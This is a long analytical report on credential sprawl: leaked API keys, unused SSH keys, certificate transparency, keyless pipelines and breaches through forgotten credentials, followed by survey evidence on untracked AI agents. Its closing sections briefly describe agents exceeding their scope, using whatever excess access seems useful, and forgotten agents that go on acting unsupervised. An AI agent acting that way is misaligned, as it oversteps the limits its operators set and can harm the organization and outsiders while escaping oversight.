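The same reasoning applies to keys. The number of live keys, or the stock, changes each year by the number created minus the number retired:

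next year's stock = this year's stock + keys created − (retirement rate × this year's stock)

If a company creates the same number every year and always retires the same fraction, the stock grows until creation and retirement are equal. It then stays at:

settled stock = keys created per year / retirement rate

The table applies this to an invented company that starts with no keys and creates 1,000 a year.

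| Share of keys retired each year | Settled stock | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1 |
| 25% | 4,000 | 2.4 |
| 9% | 11,100 | 7.3 |
| 3% | 33,300 | 23 |

The last two rows use the two revocation rates from GitGuardian's data. Those rates describe leaked secrets that were already a few years old, so they only illustrate how much the retirement rate matters. A company that retires 3% of its keys a year ends up with three times as many keys as one that retires 9%.

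The company would take a long time to notice. After ten years it would have about 6,800 keys at the 9% rate and about 8,800 at the 3% rate. These totals look similar, but the company would already be more than halfway to its limit at the 9% rate and only about a quarter of the way at the 3% rate.

A one-off clean-up has a temporary effect. If the company with 11,100 keys deletes half of them and changes nothing else, it will be back up to about 8,300 after seven years. To keep the number down, it has to create fewer keys or retire a larger share of them every year.

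A single retirement rate is too simple, however, because some keys have an attentive owner and others have none. Suppose a company creates 1,000 keys a year, and staff look after 900 of them and retire them after an average of six months. Nobody looks after the other 100, and the company retires only 3% of such keys each year. The totals eventually level off at about 450 well-kept keys and 3,300 neglected ones, so neglected keys make up 88% of the company's keys even though they are only 10% of those it creates.

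A mixture like this could also explain why revocation slows down. Attentive owners revoke their keys in the first days or weeks, so the remaining keys increasingly belong to people who were never going to act. The rate can fall even if nobody becomes more careless. If this is the main reason, a company's average time to retire a key could look excellent while its stock of neglected keys keeps growing.

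Rapid growth in the number of keys can also hide a failure to retire old ones. If a company retires 10% of its keys a year and creates the same number every year, 73% of its keys will eventually be over three years old. If creation instead grows by 40% a year, that share eventually settles at 27%, even though the company still retires keys at the same rate. This could explain some of the decline in old Entra keys. Datadog found that 66% of Entra applications had an active key created in the past year, compared with 43% of AWS users and 41% of Google Cloud service accounts. The higher Entra figure could reflect either many new applications or regular replacement of keys in existing ones.

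### Old keys and forgotten keys

A key can be old without being forgotten. The retailer might have a five-year-old key with a named owner who checks it every quarter. Keeping that key goes against Google Cloud's advice to replace keys regularly, but the retailer knows where it is and how to revoke it. A key created last week may already have no owner. Datadog measured how old the keys were, but not whether anyone knew what they were for.

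Leaked keys aren't typical keys either. Public GitHub contains hobby projects and student work as well as company code, and GitGuardian found that 54% of the developers active there in 2025 had published their first code that year. A test key that a student leaves online forever shows little about how a bank manages its service accounts. GitGuardian is inconsistent about whether the surviving secrets include test keys. Its article on why they stay valid describes them as genuine keys to production systems and not test credentials, but its 2026 report estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact and gives test tokens as one example.

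The direction of the error is also unclear. People who paste keys into public code may be more careless than average, which would make leaked keys last longer than others. But they often receive a warning, which the owner of a forgotten key that has never leaked does not.

Some owners leave an exposed key active on purpose. One company told Demir and colleagues that its key could only add data to a single stream, and that it had accepted the risk of somebody submitting junk. Other owners were mistaken about what their keys could do. One developer of software for radio transmitters had lost track of what an exposed key could reach. The developer first said the key could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access.

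Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the warnings, 39 had not known that their keys were exposed. Most of the others had known and had left them in place. The 39 may still have known that the keys existed. The analysis covered 1,727 sites, so the replies are weak evidence of how many of the other owners had forgotten their keys.

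## Why do organizations lose track, and where have they kept it?

The retailer lost track of its export key because the developer left and nobody else had a reason to look at it. Organizations also lose track of credentials in other ways, several of which begin long before anyone resigns.

### How identities drop out of the records

Creating a credential takes seconds and rarely requires approval. In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, says that "pretty much every developer on earth" can make API keys. Anyone with a GitHub account can create a personal access token. The developer gets working software straight away, while registering the key mostly helps whoever has to clean up years later. Stricter approval could backfire; McDaniel says developers are more likely to paste a key directly into their code when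 the official process is difficult or confusing.

Some keys are created without anyone asking for them. Microsoft Azure generates long-lived keys by default when a customer sets up its AI services, and Datadog found that 97% of Azure organizations leave that setting unchanged. A developer who never uses these keys has little reason to record them.

When an owner leaves, the organization can lose what that person knew, as the retailer did. The person can also keep a copy of the key, as the South Korean government says happened at the online retailer Coupang. According to The Star's *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026), a developer who had built parts of the login system left in November 2024, and Coupang did not immediately invalidate the developer's signing key. The government accuses the developer of using the key to forge login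 tokens and get into customer accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that the privacy regulator imposed a record fine. Biometric Update reports that investigators found inadequate procedures for replacing keys when staff leave, but none of these reports suggests that Coupang had forgotten the key existed.

A move to another team is easier to miss than a resignation because the person's login stays open and the name in the record still looks right. Banerjee (2026), in *We are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security*, says that in most organizations the honest answer to who owns a particular service account is "no one". Banerjee works for a company that sells identity software and bases this claim on experience with clients, not on a count.

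Sharing makes a credential harder to retire. If a company shuts down a random fifth of its programs every year, a key that serves one program has about a 51% chance of still being needed after three years. If five programs share the key, that chance rises to about 97%, and someone has to check all five before retiring it. *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (Ylonen, 2019) describes a technically sophisticated organization in which 30,000 computers proved their identity with the same key, so the key alone could not show which computer was at the other end of a connection.

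Staff often leave a key alone when they don't know its purpose, because revoking it might break something. An outage would be immediate and everyone could see who caused it, while leaving the key in place may never cause harm. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) links this uncertainty to the slow revocation that GitGuardian measured.

Even preparing for a clean-up can cause an outage. Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, was adding a feature to show administrators when each service token had last been used, so that they could safely delete the unused ones. The change accidentally overwrote other data about the tokens. Live tokens stopped working, which disrupted many of the company's products.

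Caution slows the removal of unused keys for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. NIST's guidance, *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (IR 7966; Ylonen, Turner and colleagues, 2015), advises staff to watch the logs for 6 to 12 months before removing keys that appear unused. It recommends that this period include tests of disaster-recovery systems, which may use their keys at no other time. A job that runs once a year has only an even chance of falling within a six-month window.

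Finally, the records are spread across many systems and don't match. Companies often list employees' accounts in a central directory, but service accounts very commonly exist only on the machine that uses them, according to Ylonen and colleagues. Vaults, which are encrypted stores from which programs fetch their credentials, are meant to help but can add to the confusion. In the SE Radio interview, McDaniel describes companies with so many vaults that staff are unsure where a key belongs or whether its replacement has reached every copy.

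### Three intrusions through neglected credentials

Cloudflare has given an unusually full account of what happens when an organization overlooks a few credentials. On October 18, 2023, attackers broke into Okta, which supplied Cloudflare's login service, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare knew about the theft and meant to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff failed to replace one access token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because they wrongly believed these four were unused.

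Staff believed the four credentials were unused, but that was a poor reason to leave them alone, because revoking a credential that nobody uses breaks nothing. Prince and colleagues don't explain how staff came to believe this.

The intruder began testing the credentials on November 14, 27 days after the theft. The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and one service account had administrator rights in the bug database. Over the next nine days, the intruder opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, including some about replacing secrets and about the response to the Okta theft. The intruder also gathered 76 source code repositories, which Cloudflare treated as stolen.

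On November 23 the intruder added the service account to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert, but it had stayed live for 36 days after the theft. Prince and colleagues report that the intruder reached no customer data.

An intrusion at Microsoft began at about the same time, in late November 2023, and the company detected it about seven weeks later, on January 12 (Microsoft, 2024). The attackers, whom the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step. Microsoft (2024) described their next steps in a longer account published on January 25. They took over an old test application that used OAuth and had high-level access to Microsoft's real corporate systems. They then created more applications and used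 the old one to give the new ones a role that opens mailboxes. The emails they took included some from senior leaders and from security and legal staff.

Microsoft calls the application "legacy" but doesn't give its age, its owner or the reason for its permissions. Somebody may have known about it without reviewing what it could reach. Microsoft also says its current rules would ensure a second login step if the same team set up the test system today. The rules had improved, but nobody had applied them to this older system. Microsoft promised to bring its old systems up to current standards immediately, even if this disrupted business processes, which suggests it had put off updating some of them for fear of disruption.

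The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has published much less about its own case. *Learning from Cyberattacks* (Kahle, 2024) gives only general findings, and an accompanying update has one sentence on how hackers emailed users through an outside helpdesk system. Most of the detail comes from the intruder, who emailed users on October 20, 2024, 11 days after an earlier attack, and accused the Archive of failing to replace many API keys exposed in that attack. According to the email, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Stolen Access Tokens Lead to New Internet Archive Breach*, one token for the support desk gave access to more than 800,000 tickets sent since 2018. The message passed the usual checks for a genuine sender, which supports the claim that the token still worked.

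It is unclear how long the Archive had overlooked the token. Banerjee says that the support-desk credentials sat unused for nearly two years. But Security Affairs' *Internet Archive was breached twice in a month* says that a different token, for the Archive's source code, became exposed in December 2022, and that the Archive had reportedly replaced it several times since. If so, each new token may have ended up in the same exposed file. Malwarebytes' *Internet Archive attackers email support users* suggests that the Archive may have put off changing the support-desk token because a change can have unexpected consequences, but this is a guess.

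### Millions of SSH keys

SSH keys caused the same trouble well before cloud services made API keys so numerous. A program that logs in over SSH holds a private key, and the server keeps a file of "authorized keys", the matching public keys it accepts. In many organizations an ordinary user can add a key to that file, and it works until somebody removes it, because SSH keys have no expiry date.

Ylonen and colleagues wrote in 2015 guidance that many organizations didn't know how many SSH keys gave access to their systems or who had copies. Some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands or even millions of keys for automated access. Administrators in many organizations added keys without approval, and an added key could go unnoticed for years because few people audited the files that list authorized keys. The guidance includes no survey to support these statements and no figure for the share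 of unused keys. Two of its four authors worked for companies that sell key-management software.

Tatu Ylonen, who invented SSH, later reported that about 90% of authorized keys were unused in several large financial institutions whose logins his team had monitored. About 10% of the keys gave administrator access, and some were 10 to 20 years old. *SSH Key Management*, from Ylonen's company SSH Communications Security, describes one customer with 15,000 servers and three million keys, or 200 per server, of which 90% were no longer in use. A 2013 draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, also mentions organizations with over a million keys, but Ylonen worked on the draft too, so it isn't independent confirmation.

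Companies with tidy records had less reason to hire Ylonen's team, so 90% is probably too high for organizations in general. But an organization could reach a figure that high without creating many unnecessary keys, because attentive owners retire their keys and the neglected keys accumulate.

These figures also help explain why administrators hesitate to revoke keys. Revoking all three million at that customer would have removed 2.7 million useless keys, but also 300,000 that people or programs still relied on. Ylonen estimates that only one or two of dozens of large enterprises could have replaced their SSH keys in a reasonable time after a known breach. Ylonen also writes that "many organizations do not want to know", because security regulations would oblige them to fix whatever they found.

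Ylonen and colleagues recommend that staff find every authorized key, assign it an owner, remove it if nobody uses it and otherwise replace it. They don't expect a complete list of private keys, since a private key is short enough to type in from a sheet of paper. One early step is to move the files of authorized keys to a place where ordinary users can't edit them, so that people don't keep adding keys during the inventory. After that, most users can add a key only through the approved process, and regular scans can compare the keys on each server with the list of approvals. By 2019, according to Ylonen, dozens of major enterprises were at some stage of this work.

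### Website certificates in public logs

Website certificates have a far more complete record, and website owners don't have to maintain it. Browsers trust a website's certificate if a recognized certificate authority issued it. But any authority can issue a certificate for almost any site, and the site's owner may never find out. Ylonen notes that attackers have compromised such authorities and that failures of this kind have produced tens of thousands of unauthorized certificates.

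Engineers at Google developed a remedy called Certificate Transparency, which works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which commits its operator to publishing the entry within a fixed period, typically a day.
3. The authority normally puts the receipts into the final certificate.
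4. When someone visits the site, the browser looks for the receipts and blocks the connection with a warning if they are missing.

Chrome and Safari have required this for new certificates since 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop in 2025. Log operators can add entries but can't remove or alter them without outsiders being able to detect it. A company can therefore search the logs for its own domain names and find certificates that its staff never registered internally. The logs stay nearly complete because public websites need certificates that browsers accept.

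A certificate that nobody renews stops being valid when it expires. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Suppose a company abandons 100 websites a year at random times and stops renewing their certificates. On a typical day, about 55 abandoned websites would still have valid certificates if certificates lasted 398 days, compared with about six if they lasted 47.

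The shorter limit has a drawback for record-keeping. Staff would have to replace each 47-day certificate about eight times a year, so most companies will need to automate renewal. A script on a forgotten server can then keep renewing its certificate for as long as the server runs, so a renewal is evidence that the server still works but not that anyone needs it.

A log entry also lacks much of what an inventory should contain. It gives the domain names, the issuing authority and the dates, but not the person responsible for the certificate. Certificates that a company issues for its own internal machines don't have to appear in the public logs.

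SSH certificates show how much record-keeping depends on the browser's check. OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, has its own certificate format. Ylonen and colleagues found that most organizations kept no systematic record of the certificates they had issued. A server that trusts the signing key will accept certificates that aren't listed in its own files, so an administrator often can't work out who has access by inspecting the server. With ordinary SSH keys, the administrator could at least read the list of accepted keys. Ylonen suggests that something similar to Certificate Transparency might help.

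### Code pipelines that don't store keys

A code pipeline automatically tests new software and installs it, often in a company's cloud account. Many pipelines log in to that account with a long-lived key. Keyless authentication replaces the key with a trust rule. An administrator at the retailer could write a rule that lets one named code project update the online shop. Each time the pipeline runs, the pipeline service signs a statement that identifies the project. The cloud provider checks the statement against the rule and returns a credential that expires soon, often within an hour.

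Datadog examined how organizations log in to each cloud from GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. On AWS, the share of organizations that used only keyless authentication rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The shares for the other two large providers were far lower in 2026.

| Cloud provider | Only keyless | Both methods | Only long-lived keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
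| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

Keyless authentication is more common on Azure than the 5% figure suggests. Some 57% of Azure organizations use it for at least part of their work, compared with 35% on Google Cloud. But most of those Azure organizations also kept using long-lived keys. Among organizations using any keyless authentication, only 9% have switched completely on Azure, compared with 63% on Google Cloud and 71% on AWS. An organization that adds the new method without retiring the old one has more to keep track of than before.

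Datadog's figures cover only its own customers and count organizations, not pipelines. They also come from records of successful logins, so they miss old keys that no pipeline has used lately. Some of the 54% may therefore still have forgotten keys that work. To prevent new ones, Datadog suggests that companies block the creation of long-lived keys.

Banerjee considers the goal of listing every machine identity obsolete, since many credentials now exist for only seconds or minutes. Attackers can still use stolen credentials before they expire. In a 2026 attack involving Trivy, a security scanner, intruders stole credentials from running pipelines and reused them within minutes. Banerjee is right that a list of individual tokens would be out of date before anyone read it. A list of trust rules is more practical because it is shorter and changes more slowly, and deleting a rule prevents the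 cloud provider from issuing more credentials under it.

### Identities that are on record and still forgotten

Records of identities seem to last where an unrecorded identity doesn't work or soon expires, as with website certificates and keyless pipelines. They decay where recording is a separate task that people can skip without losing access, as with private SSH keys.

Microsoft's test application doesn't fit this pattern. This kind of OAuth application needs an entry in the company's directory before it can obtain a token, so Microsoft's own systems must have listed it all along. Authorized SSH keys don't fit either. A server accepts only the keys in its file, and Ylonen and colleagues consider it an advantage that anyone inspecting the server can reliably determine who has access. Yet about 90% of the authorized keys at the financial institutions Ylonen's team monitored were unused.

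The pattern therefore holds for only some of the facts in an inventory. A system that rejects unlisted identities needs a record of which identities exist and what they may do, so it keeps those two facts accurate. It runs just as well without a record of who is responsible for an identity or whether anyone still needs it. Nobody at the financial institutions had tracked whether identities were still needed, and the facts missing at Microsoft were probably of the same kind.

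Expiry can reveal whether anyone still needs an identity, but only if a person has to decide on each renewal. With keyless authentication, the retailer's developer would have left no key file behind. But the trust rule and the nightly schedule would have remained after the developer resigned, and the export job would have received a new credential every night.

Coupang's case suggests that a system also needs to check whether a token was properly issued. Its login system accepted forged tokens because they carried a valid signature. According to The Star, the government told Coupang to detect and block tokens that had not gone through the normal issuing process. Browsers make a similar check when they look for a log's receipt as well as the authority's signature.

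Cloudflare is an exception in the other direction, because its staff replaced all but four of the thousands of credentials stolen from Okta even though this was a separate duty. The four they missed were enough to let an intruder in. After the intrusion, staff replaced every production credential, more than 5,000, in an emergency project that ran from November 27 to January 5. Prince and colleagues write that the project occupied a large part of the technical staff and was the company's highest priority. Few organizations could work that way all the time.

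## Are AI agents being lost in the same way?

Most of the direct evidence about lost agents comes from surveys of security staff. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, ran four between September 2025 and January 2026. Each was funded by a company that sells identity or security products for agents. That company also helped write the questions, while CSA's own analysts processed the answers.

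### What security staff report

Many organizations have found agents they didn't know they had. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, with sponsorship from Token Security. Over the previous year, 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of the respondents were highly confident despite having discovered an unknown agent in the past year.

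Ownership is often unclear too. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) covers a Zenity-sponsored survey of 445 people in late 2025. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. No other survey here comes as close to measuring orphaned agents, although an agent without a defined owner may never have had one. The survey also found that 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, but an unsanctioned agent can still have an owner, such as the employee who built it without approval.

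Few organizations keep an up-to-date list of their AI agents. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a survey of 285 people conducted in September and October 2025 and sponsored by Strata Identity, found that 21% had a real-time registry of their agents. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments. The 21% sounds worse than it is, because another 32% kept records that weren't updated in real time. A further 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. Since 40% of organizations had agents in production and 31% were testing them, up to 29% may have had no agents to register.

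Agents also use shared accounts or accounts that belong to someone else, which makes them hard to pick out in a log. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 people, sponsored by Aembit. Among their organizations, 43% ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under employees' accounts. A third of respondents didn't know how often their organization replaced its agents' credentials.

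In the Token survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, retiring an agent depends on somebody remembering to do it, as it did at the retailer.

Two other companies have published widely quoted figures. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, estimates that large firms in the United States and Britain run 3 million agents. It says that 47% of them, or more than 1.5 million, are "ungoverned", with no active monitoring or security, but 47% of 3 million is 1.41 million. The estimates are based on a survey of 750 technology executives. The polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain, all at firms with at least 250 employees, according to another Gravitee release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*.

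Gravitee is also the source of an often-repeated figure on shared keys. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Neither figure appears in Gravitee's announcement of the executive survey. Shadow AI Watch, a website about unapproved AI, attributes both to Gravitee but describes the 45.6% more narrowly, as the share of teams whose agents use shared keys to log in to one another. It also mentions a separate Gravitee survey of 919 technical staff. The 45.6% may therefore describe a different practice and different respondents than the usual citations suggest. The Aembit survey's figure of 43% for shared service accounts gives some support to the idea that sharing is common.

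Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* has the only large count that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Over 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with Microsoft tools that require little or no programming. Microsoft counted an agent as active if it was in production and had talked with a user or run on its own at least once in the last 28 days of November 2025. The count shows how widely these companies use such agents, but not how many each company has or whether its security team knows about them.

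Microsoft also states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. The figure comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, who could only estimate how many of their colleagues had done so.

### What finding an unknown agent proves

In the Token survey, 82% of enterprises reported discovering agents they hadn't known about. According to CSA's headline, these enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the agents they reported were no longer unknown. A company that searches its network every month will find more of them than one that never looks. Some of the other 18% may have excellent records, while others may never have searched.

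The 82% is also a percentage of organizations, not of agents, and an organization with many agents is likely to have missed at least one. If a company has 170 agents and each has a 1% chance of being absent from the inventory, the chance that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.99^170, or about 82%. A company with only four agents would have about the same chance if each agent were 35% likely to be absent. The survey result is therefore compatible with inventories that list 99% of agents and with inventories that list only 65%.

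Respondents also disagree about what an agent is. In the Strata survey, 58% estimated that their organization had 1 to 100 agents in total. About six months later, respondents to Palo Alto Networks' survey reported 79 agents for every person. Growth can't explain a gap that large. CSA acknowledges that the Strata answers reflect confusion over what counts as an autonomous agent.

Where unknown agents turned up suggests that the boundary between agents and ordinary scripts matters. Respondents to the Token survey most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by software subscriptions with built-in automation and workflows made by developers (40% each). One company might count a nightly script that asks a language model to summarize a file as an agent, while another might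 count it as an ordinary script. If it counts as an agent, some of the unknown agents that appear new are old scripts that were already unknown and have since had a model added.

None of these surveys gives a rate of loss. Respondents reported either what they had found during a year or how things stood when they answered, and nobody went back to the same organizations later to see which entries had become inaccurate.

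### Government inventories of AI

Government auditors, who have no identity product to sell, have checked how well public bodies list their AI systems when the rules require it. These lists cover all kinds of AI, and most entries are probably not agents.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses of AI, most still at the planning stage. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. The Department of Homeland Security responded by sending GAO its next inventory, and GAO found gaps in that one too.

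GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the government had been developing the inventory requirement since 2020. Officials could not determine why earlier inventories were missing, and blamed a lack of documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, adds that officials believed the agency had no AI uses to report between 2021 and 2023, and that in 2024 it kept an inventory without publishing it. That year a senator asked why the agency hadn't reported uses it had already publicly acknowledged, such as fraud detection in its loan programs.

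This case resembles the retailer's because staff left in both, but the agency lost the history of its record-keeping. There is no sign that it lost control of an AI system.

Dutch public bodies had registered few of the AI systems they knew about. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 government organizations, which together reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that not every system had to be registered, so the remaining 95% were not all violations. The Court of Audit also found that organizations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. In August 2025, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still not progressing well enough, according to Privacy Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie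 op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025).

The Dutch organizations could name the 433 systems as soon as auditors asked, so they still had the knowledge but hadn't put it in the central list. That is easier to fix than a loss like the retailer's, provided somebody asks before the people who know have left. Most of the organizations also had few systems to remember, since 88% used no more than three.

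The US inventory has since grown quickly. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 for 2024. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, puts the rise at nearly 70%, which implies about 2,100 uses for 2024. Agencies may have added late entries to the 2024 list. If so, the first published version was missing roughly 350 uses. Agencies marked about 9% of the 2025 entries as retired, so at least some agencies record when they stop using a system. The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community.

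Even a complete version of this inventory would not list every agent. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to report every instance of AI in commercial software individually. Agencies certify each year that such uses exist and report them in consolidated form, so a single entry could cover one assistant or thousands.

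### The keys that agents add

An agent needs one credential for the model it runs on and usually others for its tools. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public code in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Leaked secrets of all kinds rose by 34%, to 28.65 million, while the number of published code changes rose by 43%. Leaks of AI-service secrets therefore became about 27% more common per code change (1.81 / 1.43 = 1.27), while leaks overall became slightly rarer.

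AI-service secrets still made up only about 4.5% of all the leaks. Many of them probably belonged to chatbots or experiments rather than agents, and a leaked key isn't necessarily forgotten.

The keys in tool-connection files are more closely linked to agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting a language model to outside tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell developers to paste an API key straight into the configuration file. A developer who follows such a guide creates the same kind of long-lived, hard-to-trace credential that the retailer's export script used.

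Similar habits appear in private systems. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) reports data from more than 1,200 organizations that use the products of Orca, a cloud-security company. Among those that had adopted AI, 29.5% kept at least one AI credential in an insecure place. In the Strata survey, 44% of respondents said they used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords.

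The cloud provider's default setting seems to affect how many long-lived keys exist. Azure creates such keys automatically for its AI resources, and as noted earlier, 97% of Azure organizations leave this setting unchanged. Datadog found that nearly half of the organizations using Google's Gemini service had long-lived Gemini keys, compared with 17% of those using Amazon's Bedrock. The Azure figure includes keys that are available but unused, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share of organizations using these AI services rose from 13% to 21% on AWS, from 17% to 23% on Google Cloud and from 11% to 16% on Azure.

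AI agents closely resemble service accounts in the credentials they use. Many have the same kinds of accounts and keys, and organizations can lose track of these in the same ways. The comparison is less certain for the running agent itself.

### Why agents might be easier to track

Unlike a forgotten key, a forgotten agent costs money if it uses a commercial model. If the retailer's invoice agent cost 40 cents a night, it would still cost $146 a year after the finance team stopped needing it, and an accountant who examined the bill could find the agent.

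But a $12 monthly charge is easy to miss in a $20,000 AI bill. The bill may also show only a total for each key, so if ten agents share one key, the accountant can't tell which one incurred the charge.

Model providers also keep logs, and there are few providers to ask. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied public information on 30 widely used agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company could begin its search for agents by asking the three providers of these models which of its keys were active.

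This would work best for agents that a company builds with its own provider account. An employee who pays for a personal account won't appear in the company's records. Other agents reach the model through another company's product. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent builder, made by the business-software company HubSpot, that runs on OpenAI's models and chooses the model automatically. HubSpot is presumably OpenAI's direct customer, so a business that builds an agent there would have to get the record from HubSpot. Even when a company has the log, it can't tell from a key and a time of use who is responsible for the agent or whether anyone still needs it.

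Agent-building platforms now let employees with no programming skills create agents, which widens the group of people who might forget one. But agents built in Microsoft's tools run on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could count the active ones. A platform's list covers only the agents on that platform, however, and someone at the employee's company has to read it. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a limit. They relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some may have monitoring that the developers haven't described.

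An agent that works under an employee's own account loses its access when the employee resigns and the IT department closes the account. The retailer's service account had no such event to trigger its closure. But the agent's actions appear under the employee's name for as long as it runs, which may be one reason why 68% of respondents to the Aembit survey couldn't clearly distinguish agents from people. And if the agent has obtained a separate API key, that key may still work after the employee's login is closed.

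### Models on an organization's own hardware

Bills and provider logs don't help when an organization runs the model itself. It can download a free model and run it on its own computer or a rented server, and no outside company will record the calls. A cloud provider will still charge for a rented server, but the charge looks much like that for any other server.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how people maintain servers running Ollama, a popular program for running language models. Ollama has no built-in login check, so a server with the wrong network settings will answer anyone on the internet. The researchers searched all IPv4 addresses for such servers every day for a year from February 2025, and asked each server for its list of models and its software version.

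Ollama was visible at 152,137 addresses over the year. The number visible on a single day rose from 10,473 at the start to 16,059 at the end. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4% appeared on only one.

Long-lived servers make up a large share of the exposed servers online at any moment. The 10.3% of addresses that appeared on at least 90 days account for at least 40% of the 4.8 million daily sightings, while those that appeared once account for less than 1%. A server that moves to a new address can be counted as a new server, so some probably lasted longer than recorded.

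The long-lived servers received little maintenance. Xu and colleagues picked five known security flaws and identified the addresses whose software was too old to include the fix. By the last day of the study, at most 2.9% of those addresses had upgraded. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran outdated software. For four of the five flaws, the overall share of servers without the fix fell during the study, but mainly because new servers ran newer software. The most common version over the whole year was from 2024.

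Xu and colleagues call this "deploy-and-leave". It resembles the neglect of old keys. The evidence comes from university researchers who followed the same addresses over time. But a model server isn't an agent. It might answer one student's questions, supply the model for 50 agents or do nothing. An owner who never updates a server may also know that it exists.

The search covered only publicly reachable servers, so it would have missed well-protected servers inside company networks, which might have more careful owners. A company can run the same kind of scan on its own network and log its own model calls. Both take deliberate effort, whereas a commercial provider records usage for billing.

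### Why agents might be harder to track

Unlike a forgotten key, which does nothing until someone uses it, a forgotten agent on a schedule keeps acting. Suppose the retailer lets its invoice agent email suppliers about missing payments, and the finance team then moves its accounts to a new system. The agent still checks the old system every night, finds no recent payments and sends reminders about invoices the retailer has already paid. Six of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index can run agents in response to events, such as a new email or a database change, without anyone taking part.

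It would be fairer to compare the agent with the program that uses the key. The retailer's export script also kept running after its project ended, and an ordinary script could send mistaken reminders too. Constant activity even makes an agent easier to notice than an idle key, because a supplier who receives mistaken reminders is likely to complain.

Stopping an agent may be harder than noticing it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others, including IBM's watsonx and the automation tool n8n, run autonomously but had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, administrators can only stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. They can still revoke an agent's credentials if someone knows which ones it uses. In the Aembit survey, disabling identities or revoking tokens was among the most common ways to contain an agent,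 at 49%, followed by shutting down the computing environment it runs in, at 42%.

Agents also choose their own steps. A developer can read the export script and see that it touches one database, but can't tell from the invoice agent's instructions which of its tools it will use tonight. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a credential that confirms what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

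The agent's permissions still limit what it can reach, whatever it chooses to do, so the inventory entry for its access can stay accurate even if its behaviour changes every night. This is reassuring only if the permissions are narrow. In the Aembit survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need. A script usually leaves excess access unused because its code never calls for it, but an agent may try whatever access seems useful for its task.

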